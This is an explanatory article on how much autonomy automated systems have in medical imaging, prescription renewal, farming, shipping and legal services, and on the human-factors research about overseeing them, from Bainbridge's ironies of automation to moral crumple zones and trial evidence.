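# Autonomous systems in medicine, farming, shipping and legal services, and the human oversight they need

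## What autonomy, oversight and trust mean in this work

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task, including the decisions in it, without a person approving each step. Companies now offer such systems, or systems that come close, in medicine, farming, shipping and legal services, where trained people have usually made the decisions and answered for them. Human oversight is any arrangement that lets a person check, correct or stop a system. Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with machines, and how to design with that in mind. The field developed largely around aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, and much of its vocabulary comes from them.

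Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, an undated product listing for hospitals, describes a program that reports and signs off normal adult chest X-rays without a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading medical images) and sends all other studies to one. The program alone decides that an X-ray is normal, so any human check comes after the report is issued, too late to stop it.

A driverless tractor tilling a field leaves more decisions to the farmer, who chooses the field, the day and the depth of the cut. The tractor steers itself along the rows and stops if its sensors detect an obstacle. The farmer can usually stop it from a phone or tablet, and checks the work by looking at the soil.

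Either a person or software can steer a cargo ship with nobody on the bridge. An officer in a remote operations centre, a place off the ship from which people watch or control it, may study the radar and camera pictures and order each change of course. Or software may choose the course while the officer watches, ready to take over.

The debt claim comes from Garfield.Law, an English firm whose software drafts the documents a small business needs to recover an unpaid bill. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised it in 2025 as the first purely AI-based law firm, but stated that Garfield "is not autonomous" because it takes a step only where the client has approved it. The client can therefore stop the claim by withholding approval. A lawyer also checks some of the documents.

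### Automation, autonomy and remote control

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines automation as a device or system that independently performs a function a human formerly carried out. This includes a dishwasher, and a ship's autopilot that holds the heading an officer sets. Autonomy is narrower, and the autopilot isn't autonomous because the officer chooses the heading. A system that chose the heading itself, and changed it to avoid another vessel, would be autonomous for that task.

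A remotely controlled ship with nobody on the bridge has little or no autonomy if an officer ashore orders every turn. The X-ray program has more autonomy, even though it runs in a building full of doctors, because it issues reports that none of them has read. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, uses one term, maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), for both remotely controlled and autonomous ships, so a ship described as "autonomous" may still be steered by a person.

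A claim that a product is autonomous also means little unless we know which decisions it covers. The tractor steers and stops on its own, but the farmer decided to till. The X-ray program decides that a film is normal, but a doctor ordered the film and will decide what to do for the patient.

### Four stages, each with its own degree of automation

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the standard tool for describing automation in 2000. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A radar that only displays echoes automates gathering and leaves the rest to the ship's officer. A radar that also predicts which vessels will pass too close automates some of the analysis, but the officer still picks the course and gives the order.

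Here are the example tasks on that scheme, with the ship in both its versions.

| Task | Gathering | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal chest X-ray | Staff take the image | Program | Program | Program signs off the report |
| Tilling a field | Tractor's sensors | Tractor | Farmer sets the job; tractor decides when to turn and halt | Tractor |
| Ship under remote control | Ship's sensors | Officer ashore, with software aids | Officer ashore | Ship's machinery, on the officer's order |
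| Ship steering itself | Ship's sensors | Software | Software, unless the officer overrules it | Ship's machinery |
| Debt claim | Client supplies the facts and papers | Program | Program proposes, client approves | Papers go out after approval |

The tasks differ most in the third column, deciding. The 2000 model's grades for deciding are based on a ten-step scale that Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978. At the bottom, the person does everything unaided. Around the middle, the machine proposes one option and carries it out if the person approves. One step up, it carries the option out unless the person vetoes it within a set time. Higher still, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at the top it acts without regard to the person.

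The step from approval to veto matters a good deal because, if the supervisor is busy or asleep, a machine that needs approval does nothing, while one subject only to veto goes ahead. The debt claim is at the approval step. The self-steering ship is near the veto step, and the time available to intervene depends on how fast the other vessel is approaching. The X-ray program is higher up the scale, since its report goes out before any doctor sees it.

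One criticism of the scheme is that a single scale from "human does it" to "machine does it" implies that every gain in automation reduces human control, even though the farmer with a stop button has both a highly automated tractor and a good deal of control. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected. Jamieson and Skraaning, who work on human factors in complex plants, agree with another researcher, Kaber, that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the outcome probably depends on more than how people process information. It is therefore safer to use the four stages to show where a person's decision comes in than to predict how well that person will perform.

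### Operating limits

Operating limits are the stated conditions (cases, places, weather, users) within which a system may act alone. The X-ray program may act alone only on adult chest films that show nothing abnormal. A tractor's limits might be one mapped field in daylight. Garfield never acts alone, but it has similar limits. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) gives a ceiling of £10,000 per claim, and the SRA noted that the system cannot propose relevant case law. That restriction guards against hallucination, a false statement that a language model (a program trained on text to produce more text) presents as fact, such as a citation of a court case that does not exist.

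Some limits are easy to check, because a clerk can see whether the patient is an adult or the debt is under £10,000. A limit to clearly normal X-rays is harder to check, because only the program has assessed the X-ray by the time the report goes out. If the program classifies a diseased lung as healthy, the same error produces a wrong diagnosis and keeps the radiologist from seeing the X-ray.

The maker's answer is to make the program cautious. In *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, which predates the product's first clinical use, Oxipit explains that the program leaves a film to the hospital's radiologist at the slightest suspicion of an abnormality. The company limits the program to normal films because radiologists disagree with one another about subtle findings, and because they know the patient's history, whereas the program has only the image. This caution also limits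 how much work the program can take over. Oxipit says that up to 80% of chest X-rays in primary care are normal, and that the program could take over up to 30% of daily X-ray work. On those figures, radiologists could still be reading many healthy chests.

The same difficulty arises in law. LawFairy, which the SRA authorised in February 2026, uses software to apply immigration rules and refers cases that need judgement to a person. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association group on AI, told Thomas that such a system may not detect when the facts call for an exception missing from its rules. The software can refer only the cases it identifies as needing judgement, so it could miss these.

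### Kinds of oversight

Under prior review, a person approves each output before it takes effect. Under sample review, a person checks only some outputs, usually after they have taken effect. A remote supervisor watches one or more machines from elsewhere and steps in when needed. Sometimes there is no review, and people learn of a mistake from its consequences.

Prior review gives a person the chance to catch every error, but it takes a person's time for every output. Sample review cannot protect a patient or client whose case falls outside the sample, though it can reveal that a system is going wrong in some regular way, so that someone can fix it or switch it off.

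A system may move from one kind to another as its owners gain confidence. Oxipit recommends starting with a hospital's old films, then letting the program write preliminary reports that staff monitor, and finally letting it report alone, with a dashboard and periodic summaries for the hospital. Similarly, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, Garfield's founder, Philip Young, was watching all the documents at launch and planned to change to "risk-based sampling" once satisfied with them. In April 2026 Young told Thomas that users still approve every document and that a lawyer checks those a language model has helped to create, so prior review remained for at least the model-assisted documents.

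A person can be accountable for a system's output without checking it. The SRA holds named solicitors responsible for everything Garfield's system produces, and would still do so if they read one document in fifty. This accountability gives them a reason to check the documents, but it isn't evidence that they have.

The kind of oversight that is feasible depends heavily on what happens when the machine stops. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that an industrial plant should shut itself down if doing so is simple and cheap. An aircraft can't shut down in flight, so something or someone must stabilise it. A person can do that if there are several minutes to work out what is happening. If failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable,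 Bainbridge advises against building the process.

If a tractor halts in mid-field, the farmer loses an hour or so. A draft claim can usually wait a few days, so prior review suits it. A loaded ship in a busy strait cannot simply stop, so its safety may depend on the handover, the planned or emergency transfer of control from machine to person.

### The vocabulary of human factors

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. For example, a solicitor might trust software that is usually accurate and sign a draft claim that gives an invoice's due date as March, even though the invoice open on the desk shows May. Complacency is checking a machine too little because it has usually been right, as when the solicitor stops opening the invoice after two hundred drafts without errors. Requiring every solicitor to open the invoice would address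 the complacency but might not affect the bias.

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An officer who takes over a ship from ashore needs to know that a ferry is off the starboard bow, that the ship must give way to it, and that the two will collide in six minutes if neither turns. This knowledge takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in response to an alarm has not had that time to prepare.

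Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task after a machine has taken it over. In Bainbridge's example, an experienced operator could once bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but after a long period of only monitoring may overcorrect and make the output swing around its target. This loss of skill is especially harmful because people usually take over when something has already gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

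*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Trust differs from reliance, which is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. An operator may trust a machine but still do the job by hand because switching the machine on takes too long. A solicitor who signs a software-generated draft without reading it may have great faith in the software, or may just be short of time.

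Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the case at hand. A farmer with calibrated trust will let the tractor work unattended on a dry, open field and stay close when dust obscures the cameras' view. Trusting a system more than its abilities justify is called overtrust, and trusting it less is called distrust.

### Misuse and disuse

Overtrust and distrust lead to opposite failures, which Parasuraman and Riley called misuse and disuse in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is relying on it too little, by neglecting it or switching it off.

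Lee and See give accidents as examples of misuse. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. After the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course until it ran aground. In less dramatic cases of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit, and Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

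False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley traced many of them to designers who ignore the base rate, or how often the danger occurs. Suppose a tractor's detector scans the ground ahead 100,000 times, and 100 of those scans contain a real obstacle. If it catches 99% of the obstacles and wrongly reports one in 1% of the clear scans, it will raise 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. Although the detector is right 99% of the time, most of the tractor's stops are unnecessary. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more obstacles. Designers have to consider the base rate when they choose this trade-off, or the farmer may turn the detector off.

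Designers and managers share responsibility for these problems with the people at the controls. Parasuraman and Riley called it "abuse" when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the person's role becomes a by-product of the automation. Fourteen years earlier, Bainbridge had described how designers automate whatever they can and leave operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them. An officer ashore who takes over a ship only when its software can no longer handle the situation has a job of this kind.

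## Three views on what people should do when machines act

There are three views on what job that officer, or a doctor or solicitor in a similar position, should have instead. Supporters of delegation would hand a narrow task to the machine once it does the task as well as people do, and then have people check a sample of its work. Supporters of approval want a qualified person, who is accountable for the result, to approve or command every act with serious consequences. Many human-factors researchers take the design view that the person's job, whatever it is, must be designed and tested as carefully as any other part of the system.

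### Delegation, with review by sample

The American company Doctronic offers a chatbot that renews prescriptions for people in Utah. It operates in the state's regulatory sandbox, which waives some rules for a limited time so that companies can test products under supervision. Doctors were still approving every renewal in July 2026, when The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to drop that step soon.

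The case for dropping human oversight is that doctors are scarce and care is expensive. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, quotes one founder, Matt Pavelle, as saying that a renewal almost always takes less than 30 minutes from first question to pharmacy. Margaret Busse, who heads Utah's Department of Commerce, hopes the trial will show where AI can handle "low-risk interactions in medicine" and bring costs down. State officials also want to prevent lapses in medication and relieve rural doctors. The other founder, Adam Oskowitz, imagines software ordering and reading routine tests too, so that doctors could manage thousands more patients. On this argument, AI should be compared with the care people actually get, including patients who get no clinical judgement at all when their tablets run out because no appointment is free.

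Paul Philip, then chief executive of the SRA, made much the same case for Garfield. In a statement printed in the Law Gazette, he said that so many people and small businesses struggle to get legal help that "we cannot afford to pull up the drawbridge". Garfield's prices start at £2 for a polite reminder letter, which a solicitor could hardly write by hand for that price.

California's farm groups also argue that driverless tractors would keep drivers out of danger. The state's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, requires an operator at the controls. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau told its board that driverless machines are "the ultimate engineering control", according to Agri-Pulse, a farm news service. An engineering control is a change to equipment that removes a hazard, so that safety no longer depends on workers being careful. At a later hearing, also covered by Agri-Pulse,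 a Cal/OSHA engineer said tractors had caused 14 deaths between 2017 and 2022, nine of them by crushing. Removing the driver protects only the driver, and a worker on foot between the vines still depends on the machine's sensors.

Philip Young, Garfield's founder, goes further than any of them. He told Thomas that lawyers so rarely change the software's output that the person checking it "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". Michael Miiller of the state's winegrape growers said something similar about autonomous tractors, arguing that if you keep a driver on board, "you've doubled that chance for human error."

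Young's evidence doesn't establish this, though the point is serious because a reviewer can make a correct draft worse. A low correction rate could mean that the drafts are good or that the lawyers have stopped reading closely. To find out which, a researcher would have to plant known errors in some drafts, then count the errors the lawyers caught and the sound drafts they made worse.

Doctors object to judging these systems by whether they are "as good as people". Doctronic says its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to Utah's medical board that agreement rates alone do not establish that a tool is safe to use independently, and it wants to know whether the software misses clinically important problems. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Nolan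 that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale. If the chatbot handled 30,000 renewals a year and clinicians disagreed with 0.8% of its decisions, there would be 240 disagreements. Doctors checking a random 10% of decisions, as the company plans for its later stages, would see about 24 of those and miss the other 216. Not all 240 would be the machine's mistakes, though, and 24 might be enough to reveal a pattern.

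Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI policy office, replies that the system has so far been too cautious, often sending uncontroversial decisions to doctors. The state will relax review only in stages. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Boyd and a colleague wrote that the system must show consistent safety under full review before doctors start checking its decisions afterward. This order is sensible, though Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

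The safety record of a supervised trial also reflects the work of the human supervisors. Agri-Pulse reported that Monarch Tractor had logged more than 700 hours in California without a safety incident, but Anne Katten of the California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation pointed out that a trained operator had been on board throughout. Utah's record likewise reflects both a chatbot and its doctors, although the state can partly separate their contributions by logging every case where they disagree.

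### Approval by a qualified person

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state, learned of the Doctronic trial only after it had begun, and asked in April for its immediate suspension. The board wrote that each refill requires a new assessment of whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or new drug interactions have appeared, and whether the medicine is still working. Without that assessment, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

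Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, gives the example of blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list and can become dangerous if a patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds after six months that a patient's history or situation has changed. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician will consider what it means.

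The state already requires the chatbot to check most of what the board wants checked, including side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. So the dispute is limited to what a patient doesn't think to mention and the software doesn't ask about. Whyte describes the missing skill as "the ability to recognize when something isn't routine at all". X-ray software has the same difficulty recognising the films it should leave alone.

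Supporters of approval differ over whether it should be permanent. In March, the American Medical Association (2026) received a proposed resolution to draft model laws declaring that AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing. The American College of Physicians opposes autonomous prescription renewals "unless and until" independent evidence shows they are safe, effective and fair, and even then wants appropriate physician oversight.

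The equivalent demand on farms is for a driver. Operating Engineers Local 3, a union whose members run heavy machinery, opposed Monarch's petition for "driver-optional" tractors, Precision Farming Dealer (2022) reported. David Harrison, a union officer who also sat on the regulator's board, said the state should never have granted the trial. He worried partly that hazards would go unreported, because immigrant workers without a union "are the least inclined to stand up and speak". Mitch Steiger of the California Labor Federation wanted "the best of both worlds", new technology with a skilled operator still aboard. More recently, Rob Carrion, who represented Local 3 on an advisory committee, asked for more information on incidents and near misses, according to Agri-Pulse. Evidence could satisfy Carrion's request, but Steiger objected to the very idea of a driverless tractor.

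The other argument for approval is that somebody must answer for the result. A licensing board can question a doctor and take away their licence. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, wants every renewal to be traceable to a licensed clinician who has reviewed that patient's circumstances, and complains that AI health companies seek to avoid the liability clinicians bear. In legal services, Sönke Lund asked Thomas whether complaints systems are ready for disputes in which "no individual lawyer exercised judgement".

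But accountability doesn't require prior review. The SRA's arrangement makes Garfield's named solicitors accountable, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for its software. If these arrangements hold up in a real dispute, an injured client or patient has someone to make a claim against even when nobody reviewed the case beforehand. The case for approving every act therefore rests on the argument from context, which works only if the reviewer would notice what the machine missed.

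Each camp also questions the other's motives. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank whose template is the basis for many state bills to license AI medical services, attributes the resistance mainly to health workers' economic fears. The Utah board wrote that financial motives had overridden patient safety. The state denied this. Both sides have money at stake, and their accusations don't establish whether the refill is safe for a patient.

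### Blame without control

Nicholson Price, a law professor, told Michigan Law that clinicians "often aren't great at catching AI errors" because they lack the time and training and come to defer to a machine that is usually right. The American College of Physicians warns of this tendency, called automation bias, in the same letter that asks for physicians to keep signing off, though the bias would affect those physicians too.

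If reviewers can't reliably catch errors, their approval may do little except determine who takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

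One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident but chose to keep the reactor running.

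In the other main case, Air France Flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors over the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot could not work without them and left the pilots in control. They raised the nose when they needed to lower it, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly so long as it leaves the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot's failure counts as a malfunction.

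The blame in these cases was more incomplete than false. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made Three Mile Island worse, and that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover. The person nearest the machine does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Those accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, whereas Three Mile Island and the Air France crash were news at once.

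A doctor who approves renewals quickly could end up as a crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failure. If the chatbot never asked a patient on blood thinners about signs of bleeding, and the patient bled, the doctor could lose their licence despite having seen only the chatbot's summary.

Supporters of approval can fairly reply that the crumple zone is an argument only against nominal approval. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines cannot answer to society, but objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the designer's. The American College of Physicians wants developers to be accountable as well, and Public Citizen insists that oversight be "substantive, not symbolic". A reviewer with enough time, the right information and the power to refuse is not in a crumple zone. An employer can't establish those conditions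 by writing them in a job description and would have to test whether reviewers can do the work.

### Designing and testing the human role

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Bainbridge explained why jobs supervising automated systems go wrong. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people expected, and each irony she described leads to another.

Designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable. But designers also make errors, and their errors are built into the plant. The operator is usually left to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

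Even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge argues that even an alert operator has "an impossible task". The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the owners automated the task because human judgement wasn't good enough for it, the operator has no sound basis for overruling the machine.

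Deskilling makes taking over even harder. The operators of 1983 had once run their plants by hand and still relied on that experience, which their successors would not have. The last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's arguments apply only partly to doctors and solicitors. She was writing about processes that keep moving while the operator thinks, and remarked that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. A solicitor can put a draft claim aside and read the invoice, so the argument about checking in real time mostly doesn't apply, though it applies fully to a ship. The argument about attention still applies to a solicitor checking the two-hundredth draft of the week.

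Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum": as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, the people overseeing it know less about what is happening and are less likely to be able to take control when needed. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) attributes this to poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency and loss of mental engagement. Software that learns from data makes oversight harder, because users can't inspect its reasoning and its behaviour may change over time. People are also bad judges of their own awareness; an analysis of 37 studies found very little relationship between how aware people thought they were and how aware they actually were.

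The accident record supports part of this. Endsley cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand the automation or work with it. These accidents show that takeovers sometimes fail, but not that they fail more often as automation improves. Elish notes that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer overall.

A more reliable machine can make accidents rarer or more common, depending on how well its supervisor catches failures, as some invented figures show. Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 hours and its supervisor stops nine in ten failures from causing an accident. That leaves one accident in 10,000 hours. A better machine fails once in 10,000 hours, but its supervisor is out of practice and stops only half the failures. That leaves one accident in 20,000 hours, so the change halves the accident rate. But if the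 original supervisor had stopped 99 failures in 100, the old arrangement would have had one accident in 100,000 hours, and the change would make accidents five times as frequent. The machine's failure rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the change improves safety.

### Whether the design view gives a rule for deployment

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) criticise their own field in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, objecting to the treatment of people as components whose variability engineers should reduce. They argue that systems work largely because people adapt to conditions the designers never imagined. In one study they cite, anaesthetic teams had to rearrange a new monitor's display before each procedure to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. An assessor who counted departures from the instructions as errors would have faulted the teams for this, even though it made the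 monitor usable.

This is a good argument against specifying the human role on paper, but a weaker one against testing it, since researchers found the problem by watching real teams at work. Testing also has limits. Bainbridge conceded that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommended training people in general strategies.

A manager deciding whether to switch on a system may complain that human-factors researchers list difficulties but never say when to go ahead. The complaint has some merit. *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an article in a human-factors journal, calls the human-factors community "strangely quiet" on AI and says it should contribute to the choice between replacing people and assisting them.

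Still, Bainbridge's older work does give designers a rule for when a person cannot be the safeguard at all, in its advice on shutdown, stabilisation and processes too dangerous to build. For the remaining cases, Endsley wants developers to test people and AI together before using a system in any safety-critical setting, and to repeat the tests when the system changes. The tests should show whether users understand the system and can detect and overcome its problems in realistic conditions. Together, these recommendations mean that if safety depends on a person doing something, developers should not deploy the system until people like the intended users have shown they can do it. If they can't, the developer may change the job, make the machine safe without human action, or leave the system switched off.

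The condition doesn't specify how many missed errors a regulator should tolerate, which is partly a judgement about how much harm to accept for how much benefit. The other two views don't specify a number either. The standard "as good as people" depends on which people are meant and what their workload is. A rule that a doctor must approve everything implicitly permits whatever share of errors doctors miss.

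Delay also has drawbacks. According to Agri-Pulse, Connie Bowen, who invests in farm technology, told California's regulator that young companies raising money on 18-month timelines would fail if they had to wait a year or more for permits. She also said that slow approvals leave workers exposed to rollovers and pesticides. The delay this condition causes varies a good deal between fields, because a developer can test a prescription reviewer on old cases in a few weeks, while testing people beside a tractor through a full season takes much longer.

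### Five questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether a patient is entitled to a decision made by a human. Much of it depends on five questions that evidence can help answer.

1. Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes? Prior review protects patients and clients only if they do. If Young is right, it may even add errors.

2. Can people learn when to rely on the machine? A doctor who trusts a chatbot equally on every drug will check the wrong renewals, however conscientious that doctor is.

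3. Can one person supervise machines from a distance? Chris Laszcz-Davis, a management member of the Cal/OSHA board, answered the demand for a driver by saying that a remote operator would still have some control. Unions doubt that this is enough, and on the automation conundrum it should get harder as the machines improve.

4. Do people keep the skills that oversight needs? Even sample review requires someone who can recognise a bad decision. Doctors who hand over the routine cases, as Oskowitz hopes, would have to stay good at judging them.

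5. What evidence of safety should come before release, and what can wait until after? Utah is gathering its evidence during a live trial. The American College of Physicians wants independent, peer-reviewed results before the software acts alone, while Endsley would have developers test the people along with the machine.

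## Autonomous tasks in medicine

### Retinal photographs

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device in American medicine to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The device, which Digital Diagnostics now sells as LumineticsCore, detects diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to blood vessels at the back of the eye. Early treatment prevents much of the resulting blindness, but patients often notice nothing until the damage is advanced, and many skip the yearly eye examination.

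Staff in a family doctor's office photograph each eye twice. The software checks whether the pictures are clear enough, prompts the operator to retake any that aren't, and then searches them for bleeding, swollen vessels and other signs of retinopathy. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, it gives a negative result and advises the patient to come back in 12 months. So the software alone decides who can go a year without seeing a specialist. It doesn't choose treatments or check for other eye diseases, and it isn't meant for patients already diagnosed with retinopathy.

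*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) describes the trial the FDA relied on. The researchers recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where the operators had no experience of photographing eyes and received four hours of training. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded separate, more detailed images of the same eyes, so the standard for comparison didn't depend on any one doctor's opinion.

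Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After adjusting for how they had recruited patients, the researchers reported a sensitivity (the share of diseased patients detected) of 87.2% and a specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) of 90.7%, both above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. Of the 581 people with a negative result, 25 had the disease, and of the 238 with a positive result, 65 didn't need the referral. The disease can still be detected in the missed patients at next year's screening if they attend.

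The main benefit of automated retinopathy tests may be that more people get screened. In the ACCESS trial of 164 young people with diabetes, published in 2024, everyone offered the automated test at their diabetes clinic completed it, while 22% of those referred to an eye specialist completed an exam there. Clinics were slow to adopt the tests. Wu and colleagues (2023) found about 15,000 American insurance claims for them up to mid-2023, although more than 30 million Americans have diabetes. The FDA has also cleared competing products, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS.

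### Chest X-rays

A chest X-ray can show dozens of conditions, so a program that classifies one as normal has to rule out much more than a retinal test does. This is why Oxipit's autonomous X-ray program, ChestLink, signs off only films it rates as normal with very high confidence.

Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran the program on old films from 1,529 patients at four hospitals in the Copenhagen area. Two chest radiologists graded each film, and a third settled their disagreements. The radiologists judged 429 films normal, and the program would have reported 120 of those by itself, or 28% of the normal films but only 7.8% of all examinations. Oxipit suggests the program could take over 30% of daily X-ray work. Hospital patients are sicker than the primary care patients Oxipit has in mind, so the program might handle a larger share of the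 films in a local clinic.

The program also classed ten of the 1,100 abnormal films as normal, including one that showed a critical condition. The hospitals' own radiologists had missed abnormalities in more than a quarter of the abnormal films. The program has an advantage in this comparison because it can leave any doubtful film to a radiologist, whereas a radiologist who called every doubtful film abnormal would send many healthy people for more tests. A hospital manager might care more that about one in 13 of the films the program would have signed off (ten of 130) showed something abnormal.

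No patient in the Copenhagen study received a report from the program. In 2022, Oxipit obtained European certification for the program's autonomous use, so hospitals and clinics in Europe may let it issue reports unattended. The company recommends introducing the program in stages, so a hospital that has installed it may not be letting it work alone.

### Breast screening

In MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast screening, the software decided much less. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, which is expensive and takes up the time of scarce specialists. The researchers randomly assigned women either to this double reading or to a system in which software scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

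A radiologist still read every scan and decided whether to call the woman back. The only decision the software made on its own was whether a second radiologist would also read the scan.

The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result but before the next screening is due. Some grow quickly between screenings, and others were visible on the scan but missed. Among 105,915 women, Gommers and colleagues (The Lancet, 2026) counted 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the double-reading group (1.76 per 1,000). The difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which met the trial's aim of ruling out an increase of 20%.

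The evidence for better detection is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. An earlier analysis of the trial found that the radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the software.

The trial measured the combined performance of the software and the radiologists, who could see its score and marks when they read the low-risk scans. It therefore does not show that software could clear those scans by itself. Most of the radiologists were also experienced readers. A programme that dropped the remaining radiologist would need its own trial, in which nobody read the low-scoring scans.

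### One renewal in Utah

The software in these three tasks classifies an image, whereas Doctronic's chatbot has to question a patient and decide whether a medicine is still suitable. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the state and the company signed in October 2025, sets out these steps.

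Suppose a woman is running out of lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure. She opens an account, proves her identity through an outside service, and photographs her pill bottle. Software reads the label and checks that the name matches hers. It then searches Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If her doctor has since changed the dose, the case goes to a clinician.

The chatbot asks the patient why she takes lisinopril and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses, and whether she has had the recommended blood tests. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, the system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to her pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI. It can't change the dose or start a new drug. It refers complicated cases and conflicting answers to a physician, and both the patient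 and the pharmacist can ask for one. She pays $4. According to Medical Economics (2026), this covers checking her identity and retrieving her records.

Under the agreement, doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. If the woman is among those patients, the system can't decide alone that she doesn't need to talk to a clinician. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

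Press accounts of these stages differ. Medical Economics reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and a later article described the second stage as a 10% sample. The difference matters for patients on riskier medicines. The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, and only five are in the class that prevents blood clots. If the count covers all patients together, doctors might review very few renewals of blood thinners before the system starts sending them unreviewed. Doctronic may choose to count by class, but the agreement doesn't require it to.

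The first stage does not end automatically at 250 patients, because the Utah Department of Commerce also requires consistent safety. The agreement lists what the company will measure, including how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no minimum score.

### How often doctors agreed

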